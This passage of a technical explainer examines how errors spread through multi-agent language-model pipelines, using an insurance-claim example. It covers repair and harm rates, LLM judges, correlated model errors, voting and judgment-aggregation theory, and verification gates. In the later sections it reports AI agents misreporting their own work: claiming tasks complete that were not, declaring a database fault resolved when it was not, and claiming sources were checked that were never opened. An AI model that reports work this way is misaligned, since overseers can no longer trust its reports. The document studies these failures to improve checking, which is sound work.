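| GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | 57.41 → 77.19 | 73.23 → 88.98 | 71.48 → 71.38 |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 81.37 → 90.87 | 99.21 → 99.21 | 79.58 → 80.57 |
| Claude, GPT-4o, Claude | 88.97 → 86.69 | 63.78 → 96.85 | 78.52 → 79.86 |
| Claude, Claude, Claude | 88.97 → 89.73 | 61.42 → 97.64 | 79.58 → 79.51 |
| Claude, Gemini, Gemini | 91.25 → 90.49 | 99.21 → 98.43 | 82.75 → 83.39 |
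| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 87.07 → 92.40 | 71.65 → 99.21 | 81.34 → 83.75 |
| Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o | 91.25 → 92.40 | 71.65 → 98.43 | 78.52 → 82.28 |
| Gemini, Gemini, Gemini | 91.63 → 93.54 | 99.21 → 99.21 | 81.34 → 85.16 |

The changes range from +36.22 points, for three Claude agents on PythonIO, to −2.28, for two Claude agents with a GPT-4o executor on AGIEval. Barrak attributes the gains to the structured handoff, but most of the largest gain came before any handoff. As a planner in the structured version, Claude already answered 96% of the PythonIO questions correctly, compared with 53.54% when it worked alone. The study does not isolate the cause of that jump, which could be a different prompt or a different way of reading the answer from the model's text.

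The two pipelines that began with Gemini and ended with GPT-4o are better evidence about the handoff. Gemini alone answered 99.21% of the PythonIO questions correctly. In the simple version, both pipelines scored 71.65%, close to GPT-4o's score of 69.29% alone, so the last agent had apparently replaced many right answers with its own. In the structured version, the same pipelines scored 99.21% and 98.43%. The critic was now leaving right answers alone, so its harm rate was much lower.

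None of this made the pipelines much better than the strongest model alone. On AGIEval, Gemini scored 92.40% alone and 93.54% when it filled all three roles, a difference of three questions. On PythonIO, the best pipelines only matched the strongest single model. Barrak estimates that the structured pipelines cost about two to three times as much as single models.

### Counting repairs and assigning blame

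Barrak defines a repair by the executor as a case where the planner was wrong and the executor is right, and a harm as one where the planner was right and the executor is wrong. The critic's repairs and harms are defined the same way, relative to the executor's answer. The error origin of a wrong final answer is the earliest stage whose mistake no later stage repaired. For example, if the critic changed a right answer to a wrong one, the error originated with the critic, whether or not the planner was right.

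| Model | Executor: repair | Executor: harm | Critic: repair | Critic: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

These percentages cannot be used in the formula above. They are shares of all questions, including those with nothing to repair, and they match the AGIEval results alone, although Barrak describes them as totals across all experiments. Gemini's repair rate as an executor is low partly because, in two of its three combinations, it followed a Gemini planner, which was right about 93% of the time and left few errors to correct.

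The rates in the formula can be calculated from the counts behind the percentages. Across the eight structured pipelines on AGIEval, executors corrected 101 of the 377 wrong answers they received, or 27%, and changed 11 of 1,727 right answers to wrong ones, or 0.6%. Critics corrected 78 of 287 wrong answers, also 27%, and changed 19 of 1,817 right answers to wrong ones, or 1%. As a result, accuracy rose from 82% after the planner to 86% after the executor and 89% after the critic.

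If those rates stayed the same, further stages would keep raising accuracy until it reached about 96% to 98%. The rates would probably change, because the averages combine strong models correcting GPT-4o's many errors with models that had little to correct. Three Gemini agents together scored only about one point above Gemini's average as a planner.

Barrak concludes that the planner matters most, and at least 198 of the 228 wrong final answers on AGIEval originate with the planner by this definition. The count is that high partly because of the definition. When a planner makes a mistake and two later agents fail to correct it, the planner gets all the blame, even if the executor replaced the planner's wrong answer with a different wrong answer. An insurer could just as reasonably treat the same 198 cases as failures of review.

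Calculating any of these figures also requires a list of right answers. An insurer has no such list when it decides a claim, and it may never find out that it paid one wrongly. Barrak suggests substitutes such as tests, separate verifying agents or checks that repeated answers agree.

*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead uses the trace to estimate how likely each agent is to be wrong. The method learns separately how right and wrong upstream agents affect the next agent, weights these effects by the estimated risk that the upstream agent is wrong, and carries the result forward. In sequential systems, tracking risk over several steps raised the score by 0.03 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means telling right agents from wrong ones perfectly. This gain is small, so such estimates are still far from replacing known answers.

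### When reporting an error counts as making it

Open-ended text can't be checked against a single correct letter like a multiple-choice answer, so researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an output is wrong. This method can fail badly in a pipeline, as Rodrigues (2026) found in his own work and reported in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*.

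Rodrigues had three agents plan a trip. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in the other each received the others' full outputs. A judging model then compared the outputs with six facts and flagged any incompatible statements. In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, Rodrigues reported that sharing outputs raised the error rate from 0.492 to 0.658, and concluded that the agents were contaminating one another. A later, unpublished version of the experiment showed a larger rise, from 0.289 to 0.554.

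The judge had counted every mention of the wrong city as an error. If the planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task specified Barcelona, the judge marked it wrong about the destination, even though the planner had caught the error. By the same standard, a coverage agent that opened the plumber's note and wrote "the record gives seepage, but the plumber ruled it out" would score worse than one that didn't mention seepage.

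Rodrigues could not re-score the June runs because he had saved only the judge's summaries. For the later experiment he had the full outputs, and three models from three suppliers labelled each fact according to whether the agent asserted a wrong value itself or only attributed it to someone else. The apparent contamination disappeared when he counted only what agents asserted, with the effect of sharing falling from +0.265 to −0.021 (95% confidence interval −0.046 to +0.004). The booking agent had passed the wrong city to two agents, the planner and the advisor. Of 50 outputs from these two, 49 attributed the wrong city to another source, one gave the right city and none adopted the wrong one. Rodrigues has withdrawn the original claim.

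The corrected result also has weaknesses. No human has checked the labels, only ten trials used full sharing, and the agents had instructions to point out discrepancies. In a further experiment with 40 trials in each condition, the effect was −0.051 when two judging models had to agree that an agent had asserted an error, and +0.016 when either model's judgment was enough. Agents still reported discrepancies without instructions to do so.

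Sharing may even help with newer models. When Rodrigues used Claude Opus 5.5 for all three agents, in 16 trials per condition, the rate of asserted errors fell from 0.156 without sharing to 0.018 with it. Opus 5.5 was also the judge for those two figures, but the drop was similar when a second Claude model was the judge.

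## How a coordinator combines judgments

A coordinator that receives several findings has to combine them into one result. Sometimes the agents have all judged the same question, as when three models each read the plumber's note and decide whether the damage came from a slow leak. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. In other pipelines, each agent judges a different premise of one conclusion, as the coverage agent and the fraud agent do. "Covered" and "not genuine" can both be true, so the coordinator can't combine them by counting votes. It needs a rule for what follows from them.

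### Four combining rules

Developers can choose among four main kinds of rule, and each leaves something out of the result.

| Rule | What the coordinator does | What the result hides |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Takes the answer that most agents gave | How close the vote was, and whether the majority relied on a single source |
| Weighted vote | Counts some agents' answers more than others' | Who set the weights, and on which cases |
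| Fixed logical rule | Applies a formula, such as "pay only if covered and genuine" | How sure each agent was |
| Free synthesis | Has a model read the findings and write a conclusion | Which finding decided the matter |

A logical rule can also combine answers to the same question, and the choice of rule changes which mistakes the system makes. Suppose two fraud models each wrongly flag 10% of honest customers, independently of each other. If the insurer refuses a claim only when both models flag it, it wrongly refuses 1% of honest customers. If one flag is enough, it wrongly refuses 19%, but it also catches more fraud.

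*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports this trade-off in real data. Its classifiers use recordings of city council meetings to identify which speakers are members of the public. When two classifiers had to agree, 93.0% of the speakers they labelled as members of the public were. When only one of the two had to label a speaker as public, the system found 85.4% of the public speakers, the highest share of any combination. A majority vote of three classifiers gave the best balance between the two measures.

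The lead agent in Anthropic's Research feature uses free synthesis. Unlike a vote, this method allows a model that reads the agents' reasons to side with one agent that opened the plumber's note over two that relied on the record. But there is no written rule to check in advance, and the model may weigh the same findings differently in the next claim.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for voting comes from the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out, it concerns a choice between two options and a group that decides by majority. It has two premises about the voters. Each is right with the same probability p, which is above one half (competence), and no voter's mistake makes another's more or less likely (independence). For an odd number M of voters, the chance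 that the majority is right is then

P = Σ C(M,k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than M/2,

where C(M,k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time reach 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. Five reach 0.942, and as the group grows the chance approaches 1. Below one half, the theorem works in reverse. Three judges who are each right 40% of the time are right together only 35% of the time.

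Unless the judges are independent, the accuracy of each one is a poor predictor of the majority's accuracy. In all four rows of this table, each of the three judges is right on 80% of claims.

| How the three judges' mistakes coincide | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Never two on the same claim | 100% |
| Independently | 89.6% |
| Always all three together | 80% |
| Always exactly two together | 70% |

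In the last row, three different pairs of judges are each wrong on a separate 10% of the claims, so the majority is wrong on 30% of the claims, more than any single judge. A developer who has tested the models only separately cannot tell which row applies.

The simple theorem also gives everyone an equal vote, which can make the group less accurate than its best judge. If one judge is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and all three judge independently, a majority vote is right only 79% of the time. List (2005), in *Group knowledge and group rationality*, gives the standard correction of weighting each vote in proportion to log(r/(1 − r)), where r is the judge's reliability. The weights here are about 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the best judge always outvotes the other two and accuracy rises to 90%. The correction still assumes independence, and it requires reliabilities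 that an insurer can estimate only from claims whose right answer it knows.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that the two premises are in tension. For example, if an insurer gives all three models the plumber's note, each becomes more competent, but a smudged word can mislead all three at once. The two authors therefore reject the theorem's most striking conclusion, that a huge group is practically infallible.

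### How many judges a panel is worth

Statisticians describe the tendency of two judges to err on the same cases by a correlation, ρ. It is 0 when their mistakes coincide only as often as chance would produce, and 1 when they always coincide. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of judges who are right, for n judges with accuracy p and average correlation ρ:

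p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent judges the second factor is 1, and the variance shrinks towards zero as n grows. A correlated panel has the same variance as a smaller independent one, whose size is the effective number of judges:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If every pair of judges has a correlation of ρ = 0.4, three judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and nine are equivalent to 2.1. However many judges the insurer adds, the equivalent number stays below 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives such a ceiling for panels in which every pair of judges has the same positive correlation.

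The effective number measures how much noise a panel averages out, and it doesn't translate directly into accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates the error itself under one particular model. Each judge's tendency to err depends partly on a factor that all the judges share and partly on chance. As judges join, the chance parts cancel out and the shared part remains. The majority's error rate approaches

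Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

where α is each judge's accuracy, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is now the correlation between the underlying tendencies, which is a different number from the correlation between the mistakes. For α = 0.8 and ρ = 0.4, the limit is about 9%. Three independent judges with the same accuracy err 10.4% of the time, so an unlimited panel of correlated judges would do only slightly better than three independent ones.

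### Whether language models make the same mistakes

The best broad evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

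Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. Buying from different suppliers doesn't prevent shared errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known link, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture.

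These percentages cannot serve as ρ in the formula for the effective number. They measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while ρ measures whether they are wrong on the same questions. A yes/no question such as "Is this loss covered?" has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that covers both kinds of similarity. It compares the observed agreement between two models, c(obs), with the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach, c(exp):

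κ = (c(obs) − c(exp))/(1 − c(exp))

Both terms use the probabilities that the models assign to the options, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would. Like Kim, Garg and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in the same family as correct, and 67% of those from a Llama model. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, probably because a judge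 that shares a mistake marks it as right. A coordinator running on the same model as the coverage agent may therefore trust that agent more than the fraud agent for reasons unrelated to the claim.

Kohli (2026) measured ρ directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven suppliers judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones.

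The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. Differences in item difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap, or 13.5% with a finer measure. Agreement was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appeared. All nine judges gave the same answer in 319 cases, and they were wrong in 29 of these. For independent judges of this accuracy, the probability of a unanimous mistake would be about one in ten thousand.

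Better weighting did not help much. The established methods closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli used the correct answers to calculate the weights.

The best single judge, at 71.8%, did as well as the whole panel, and on two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. This comparison is somewhat unfair to panels, because picking the best judge requires already knowing the right answers. In Kohli's data, the average judge scored 67.5%, so an insurer that had to choose one of these models blindly would still have gained 4.5 points on average by asking all nine.

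Two features of the experiment limit how far its results generalize. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so a model that departs from the human majority is not always clearly wrong. The judges, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer the newest models. But the panel's effective size was just as small, at 2.0, on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

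A test closer to the coverage agent's job gave a similar result. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weaker evidence that the group "knows" the answer than the paper suggests, because 15 models guessing at random on four-option questions would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

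### Shared sources and visible answers

Even two very different models will both err if they work from the same faulty material. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) combines the votes of statistical algorithms for finding causes, and notes that these votes cannot be independent because the algorithms receive the same data and work on similar principles. Adding an expert, who draws on other knowledge, diversifies the group more than adding another algorithm. If three coverage models all read a record that gives "long-term seepage" as the cause, they will probably all apply the exclusion. The insurer would gain more by having one of them read the plumber's note.

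The city council system also supports this. Its three classifiers all use the same model, which should make their errors highly correlated, but each presents the material to the model differently. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any one classifier alone. Different inputs can therefore provide some of the diversity that developers usually seek by using different models.

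Agents' judgments can also become dependent when they see each other's answers. Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time. The first answers alone, and each of the other two has a 50% chance of copying that answer and otherwise judges independently. Each agent is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 82.4% of the time instead of 89.6%, because a single copier is enough to give the first agent a majority. Despite this lower accuracy, the coordinator sees all three agents agree more often, on 72% of claims instead of 52%. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* compares a group with strongly correlated errors to an "echo chamber" and argues for examining the agents' reasoning instead of counting their answers.

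It is hard to tell how often language models conform in this way. In Barrak's pipelines, executors that received a wrong answer from the planner usually gave a wrong answer too. They may have conformed, or the questions may have been too hard for both. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to run the same agents with and without access to each other's answers. Rodrigues did this with his travel agents, which did not adopt another agent's wrong city, but they had the right city in their own instructions. A coverage agent that receives "long-term seepage" from two other agents and has no document of its own has much less reason to reject it.

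The safest arrangement is for each agent to submit its answer before seeing the others'. The coordinator can then share the agents' reasons and still have their original answers on record.

### Three models and one claim

Voting has a different problem when the conclusion depends on several premises, even if every model reasons perfectly from its own judgments. Suppose three models each judge whether a loss is covered and whether the insurance claim is genuine, and each would approve payment only if both are true.

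| | Covered? | Genuine? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model B | Yes | No | No |
| Model C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the models find the loss covered, and a majority find the claim genuine. If the coordinator accepts the majority view on each of these premises and draws the conclusion from them, it pays. If it instead asks each model "Should we pay?" and counts the answers, it refuses. Its letter to the customer then could not truthfully give a reason for refusing, because a majority rejects each possible reason.

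With three premises, all three models can refuse a claim even though each premise has a two-to-one majority in its favor. This happens if one model rejects the premise that the record is accurate, another that the loss is covered, and the third that the claim is genuine.

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. They learned of it from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, who described it in 1986 for courts with several judges. In the standard example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and a breach of it, and three judges divide as the three models do here. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, notes that a similar example had already appeared in 1921. He also explains that majority voting can produce a contradiction exactly when the agenda contains a set of three or more propositions, such as "covered", "genuine" and "don't pay", that cannot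 all be true together, although any smaller selection of them can.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that no voting rule of a broad kind, including one that requires a two-thirds majority, can solve this problem. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more judges who consider at least two separate propositions, the conjunction of the two, and its negation. Here these are "covered", "genuine", "both" and "not both".

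Each judge's set of judgments must meet three standards of rationality. It is complete if it accepts every proposition or its negation, consistent if it never accepts both, and deductively closed if it accepts everything that follows from what it has accepted. List and Pettit then place three conditions on the combining rule:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
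- Anonymity: swapping the judges' identities does not change the result.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the individual judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem states that no rule meeting all three conditions always gives the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed set of judgments.

The example of the three models shows why. Two models accept "covered", two accept "genuine", and two accept "not both". Anonymity means it doesn't matter which two. Systematicity means the rule must treat the three propositions alike, so it accepts all of them or none. If it accepts all, the group holds that the loss is covered, that the claim is genuine, and that these are not both true. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "both", which implies "covered", a proposition it has rejected. The argument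 doesn't depend on majority voting, so it applies equally to a two-thirds rule.

List and Pettit deal only with yes/no judgments and explicitly set degrees of confidence aside. A pipeline whose agents pass on probabilities can still run into the same contradiction when it turns them into yes/no decisions. If each yes in the table counts as 1 and each no as 0, the average probabilities are 0.67 for "covered", 0.67 for "genuine" and 0.33 for "both". These three numbers are compatible with each other, but a coordinator that accepts everything above 0.5 and rejects everything below it will accept "covered" and "genuine" while rejecting "both".

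### The ways out

Every way out gives up one of the requirements. The table applies the main ones to the invented claim.

| Requirement given up | Rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Majority vote, but only when the disagreements line up | None: this claim falls outside the rule |
| Anonymity | One model decides | Pay if it is A, refuse if it is B or C |
| Systematicity | Vote on the premises, derive the conclusion | Pay |
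| Systematicity and completeness | Vote only on the conclusion | Refuse |
| Completeness | Accept only what all three accept | None |
| Anonymity and systematicity | Each premise goes to its own specialist | Depends on who judges which premise |

In the first row, disagreements line up when the models can be ordered so that each proposition's supporters are all on one side of its opponents. If the number of models is odd, the middle model is always in the majority, so the group adopts that model's judgments, which are consistent. List and Pettit mention that discussion might produce this alignment. For AI agents, that would mean showing them each other's answers, which risks the loss of independence described above.

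Accepting only unanimous judgments avoids contradictions by leaving some questions open. List and Pettit doubt that many groups could function this way, but an insurer can, as long as it has employees who decide the open cases. A lower threshold also avoids contradictions if it exceeds (k − 1)/k of the votes, where k is the number of propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one. Here k is 3, so more than two thirds of the models must agree, which still means all of them when there are only three.

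Voting on the premises looks the most reasonable, because the group then acts for reasons it has accepted. But somebody has to decide which propositions are the premises, and List points out that this choice can change the result. For an insurance claim, the obvious premises seem to be "genuine" and "covered". If the coordinator instead treated "covered" and "pay" as the premises, it would accept "covered", reject "pay", and have to conclude that the claim is not genuine.

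The last row describes what List calls the distributed premise-based procedure. Different members of the group specialise in different premises, a majority of the specialists settles each premise, and the conclusion follows by logic. The insurer's pipeline is a small version of this, with one specialist for each premise and a coordinator that applies the rule. It can never produce the discursive dilemma, because each premise receives only one judgment. But disagreement between models can still affect the result. If models A, B and C were candidates for the two jobs, three of the six possible assignments would lead to payment and three to refusal, so whoever assigns the models determines the outcome. The trace will contain two confident findings and no record of the disagreement.

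Specialisation helps if it makes each judge reliable enough to make up for having fewer voters on each premise. List calculates that the necessary improvement over a generalist is often small. In a group of 50 people with two premises, if generalists judge each premise correctly with probability 0.60, two groups of 25 specialists do better once each specialist's probability exceeds about 0.64. If the generalists' probability is 0.75, the specialists' must exceed about 0.83.

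A single specialist assigned to a premise needs an accuracy above 0.896 to outperform a majority vote of three independent generalists with 0.80 accuracy each. If the three generalists always err together, the specialist only has to beat 0.80. The evidence that models share their mistakes therefore strengthens the case for one well-equipped specialist over several similar voters.

### What the rule decides in advance

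The rules differ in how often they make each kind of mistake. This table compares three models with lone specialists, assuming that each of the three judges each premise correctly 80% of the time and that all judgments are independent. The first column of percentages is for valid claims, and the second is for claims that the policy would cover but that are not genuine.

| Rule | Valid claims paid | Fraudulent claims paid |
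|---|---|---|
| Three models vote on each premise | 80.3% | 9.3% |
| Three models vote on the payment | 70.5% | 6.9% |
| All three models must favour payment | 26.2% | 0.4% |
| One specialist per premise, each right 80% of the time | 64.0% | 16.0% |
| One specialist per premise, each right 90% of the time | 81.0% | 9.0% |

A model votes to pay a valid claim only if it gets both premises right, which happens 64% of the time, so voting on the payment produces more refusals than voting on the premises. If each model were right on only 70% of premises, it would recognise a valid claim 49% of the time. Adding models to a vote on the payment would then make the insurer refuse more valid claims, while adding them to a vote on the premises would still improve the result.

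De Clippel and Eliaz show more generally, in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, that when a group's members share the same interest, voting on the premises uses their information more efficiently than voting on the outcome, for any finite number of members. An insurer may still prefer voting on the outcome, at its customers' expense, if a fraudulent payment costs it much more than a wrongful refusal, because outcome voting lets through 6.9% of these fraudulent claims instead of 9.3%.

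With these invented numbers, the two voting rules give opposite answers on 9.8% of valid claims. The models' judgments are the same under both rules, so the choice of rule determines whether those customers are paid. The person who wrote the coordinator's combining rule made that choice before any claims were filed, perhaps without noticing that there was one to make.

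## Where and how to check intermediate judgments

A combining rule cannot help the customer with the ruined kitchen floor, because it works on a record that already gives the wrong cause. Something has to compare that record with the plumber's note. Checking means comparing a judgment with something else to decide whether to accept it, correct it or send it back. A gate is a check that runs at a handoff, before the next agent uses the output.

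Detecting an error does not remove it, as Wang and colleagues' analysis of failed runs showed. A developer therefore has to decide both where to put a check and what happens after it fails.

### Four kinds of check

| Kind | What it compares the judgment with | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | The rest of the text, and what is plausible | Contradictions, wrong sums, absurd values | A plausible error that the whole text repeats |
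| Comparison with a source | The document or data behind the judgment | Misreadings, altered or invented facts | Errors in the source itself |
| Repetition | Another agent's answer to the same question | Slips that only one agent makes | Errors that both agents make |
| Test in code | The outcome of running a program | Violations of any rule a developer can write down | Anything that nobody wrote a test for |

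"Long-term seepage" is a plausible cause of a ruined floor, so a consistency check would pass the insurer's record. A second coverage agent that read the same record would repeat the mistake. A code test could confirm that the record has a date and an amount, but not that the cause is right. Only a check against the plumber's note can show that the record left out the word "no".

The easiest consistency check is to ask an agent whether its own work is right, but the answer is often unreliable. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, the stronger of two agents was right in 80.7% of the cases where it claimed to have finished a task, and the weaker one in 44.9%. The weaker agent reported failure 142 times, and the stronger one never did. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that even the best model tested barely beat chance at telling its wrong code from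 its correct code. When told only that verification had failed, the models fixed between a third and a half of their misses in one round.

Tests written in code do not depend on an agent's opinion of its own work. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a stress test in which an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had checked the database before the fault returned and found it working. All 11 runs failed the tests of the final outcome.

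Repetition is a common check because it needs neither a source nor a test. The coordinator's instructions in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) include the rule "Accept the answer only if distinct models converge on the same result." This rule is reliable only to the extent that the models err independently, and different models often make the same mistakes.

A developer also has to know which error to look for. Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 of their 95 failed runs. In those 44 runs, the original fault was a wrong decision in 16, an invented fact in 16, a corrupted handoff in six, a misread observation in four and defective instructions in two. A verifier that compares facts with sources would catch an invented fact, but it could approve a correct answer to the wrong task.

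### The Hallucination Snowball

*The Hallucination Snowball*, which Singh and Pawar presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, describes the most detailed experiment on where to place checks. They built a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks the text for consistency. Only the researcher sees the filings.

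Singh and Pawar used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of financial questions with known answers. After the researcher agent had finished, a program altered two or three of its figures per question, 346 in all. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40% and shifted percentages by 3–12 percentage points. In their illustration, Boeing's cost of goods is given as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the false figure, the writer attributes the rise to supply problems, and the reviewer approves the report, which is internally consistent.

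In the first experiment, Singh and Pawar looked for the planted errors after each stage in two ways. GPT-4o judged the text without any sources, and a program compared the numbers with reference data.

| Text from | Model judge | Program with reference data | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
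| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Stronger models did better on the researcher's text, but without sources they could judge only plausibility. The best found 87.0% of the errors. The four models in this comparison caught 71% to 98% of the errors in percentages and 49% to 86% of those in dollar amounts, where a false figure is often as believable as the true one.

The second set of pipelines ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version had no check, one had a check after the last agent, and one had a gate at each of the three handoffs. The gates compared numbers with reference data and passed a note about any wrong value to the next agent.

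| | No check | Check at the end | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

### Was it the timing?

Singh and Pawar conclude that when a developer verifies matters more than whether the developer verifies at all. Their experiment does not support so strong a claim, because the two checks differed in more than timing. The end check could only report errors, while the gates passed corrections on. A fair comparison would let the end check send the report back for revision. In the first experiment, the program still found 67.1% of the errors after the last stage, so a revision could have addressed many of them.

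The end check cannot have caused the small drop in surviving errors from 60.7% to 58.4%, because the reports in those two columns came from the same process. The drop reflects variation between runs, as does the 0.28 difference in their quality ratings. The pipeline with gates scored 0.23 below the one with no check, a smaller difference that could also be variation between runs. The loss of quality may still be real, because in 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong figure without putting in the right one. But the rater scored only internal consistency and had no access to the true figures, so it gave no credit for accuracy.

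Detection rates may also have fallen because some of the planted errors were no longer in the text by the final check. With no check at all, the share of planted values still in the text fell from 96.8% after the researcher to 60.7% in the final report, because later agents left numbers out. Other errors that the judge "missed" probably survived in a different form, as a growth rate calculated from the false figure. The two experiments ran on different models, so it is impossible to tell from them how much each explanation contributes.

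The reference data also made the task easy. The gates rejected a correct value only once in 266 interventions, but a program can't compare "long-term seepage" with a handwritten note as easily as it can compare a value with reference data. The models were small or old by 2026 standards, and Singh and Pawar didn't test errors below 5%, which would be harder to find.

### What the three gates did

The first gate flagged 75.4% of the planted errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. If the gates had been independent, together they would have missed about 10.6% of the errors (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) and caught about 89.4%. They caught 76.9%, only 1.5 percentage points more than the first gate alone. All three ran the same program, so an error in a format that the first gate couldn't match would usually get past the others too.

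Singh and Pawar therefore recommend spending on the first gate and call the last one economically unjustified. But their 10.7% figure for the last gate is a share of all 346 errors, and only about 85 of those were still in the text at that point. If all its flags were on errors still present, the last gate caught about 44% of them.

The shares of planted errors still present after each agent also suggest that the later gates did useful work.

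| Text from | No check | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| Reviewer | 60.7% | 16.2% |

The first gate flagged three quarters of the errors, yet 70.2% were still in the analyst's text, so the analyst evidently kept many flagged values. Of the errors in the analyst's text, 35% reached the writer's text in the pipeline with gates and 71% in the one without. In the last step, 66% of errors got through with gates and 92% without. Repeating a warning may therefore have helped more than finding new errors. A run with only the first gate would settle the question, but Singh and Pawar did not do one.

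### Does a coordinator notice a specialist's error?

In a centrally coordinated pipeline, the coordinator is the natural place for a check because it receives every finding. In several experiments, researchers have planted faults to see which ones it detects.

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted faults in short chains of calculations run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and then in the same calculations presented as a loan approval. When a tool failed visibly, the agent worked out the result by hand and reached the right answer in all 30 runs of the original version and 70% of runs of the loan version. When the fault was a corrupted value or two conflicting reports from subagents, it never reached the right answer. Retrying reproduced the error because the fault was still in the input. Chen and colleagues work for a vendor, Anote, and acknowledge that some of these zero success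 rates result from how they built the chains. *AgentCheck* (2026) reports a similar but smaller gap with five agent configurations. On average, they handled failed tool calls well in 8.6 to 10 of 10 cases, depending on the fault, but bad data in only 4.2 to 5.2.

A false finding looks like any other finding, so it doesn't give an agent the reason to act that a visible failure does. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which a lead agent worked with agents acting for other people or companies. It found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. In one run the lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without having opened any of the four. Agents made checks only where the rules of the exchange forced them to. However, the agents often had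 no access to each other's files, so in many runs the lead agent could not have checked. The study also relied partly on automatic tagging, which may have missed exceptions.

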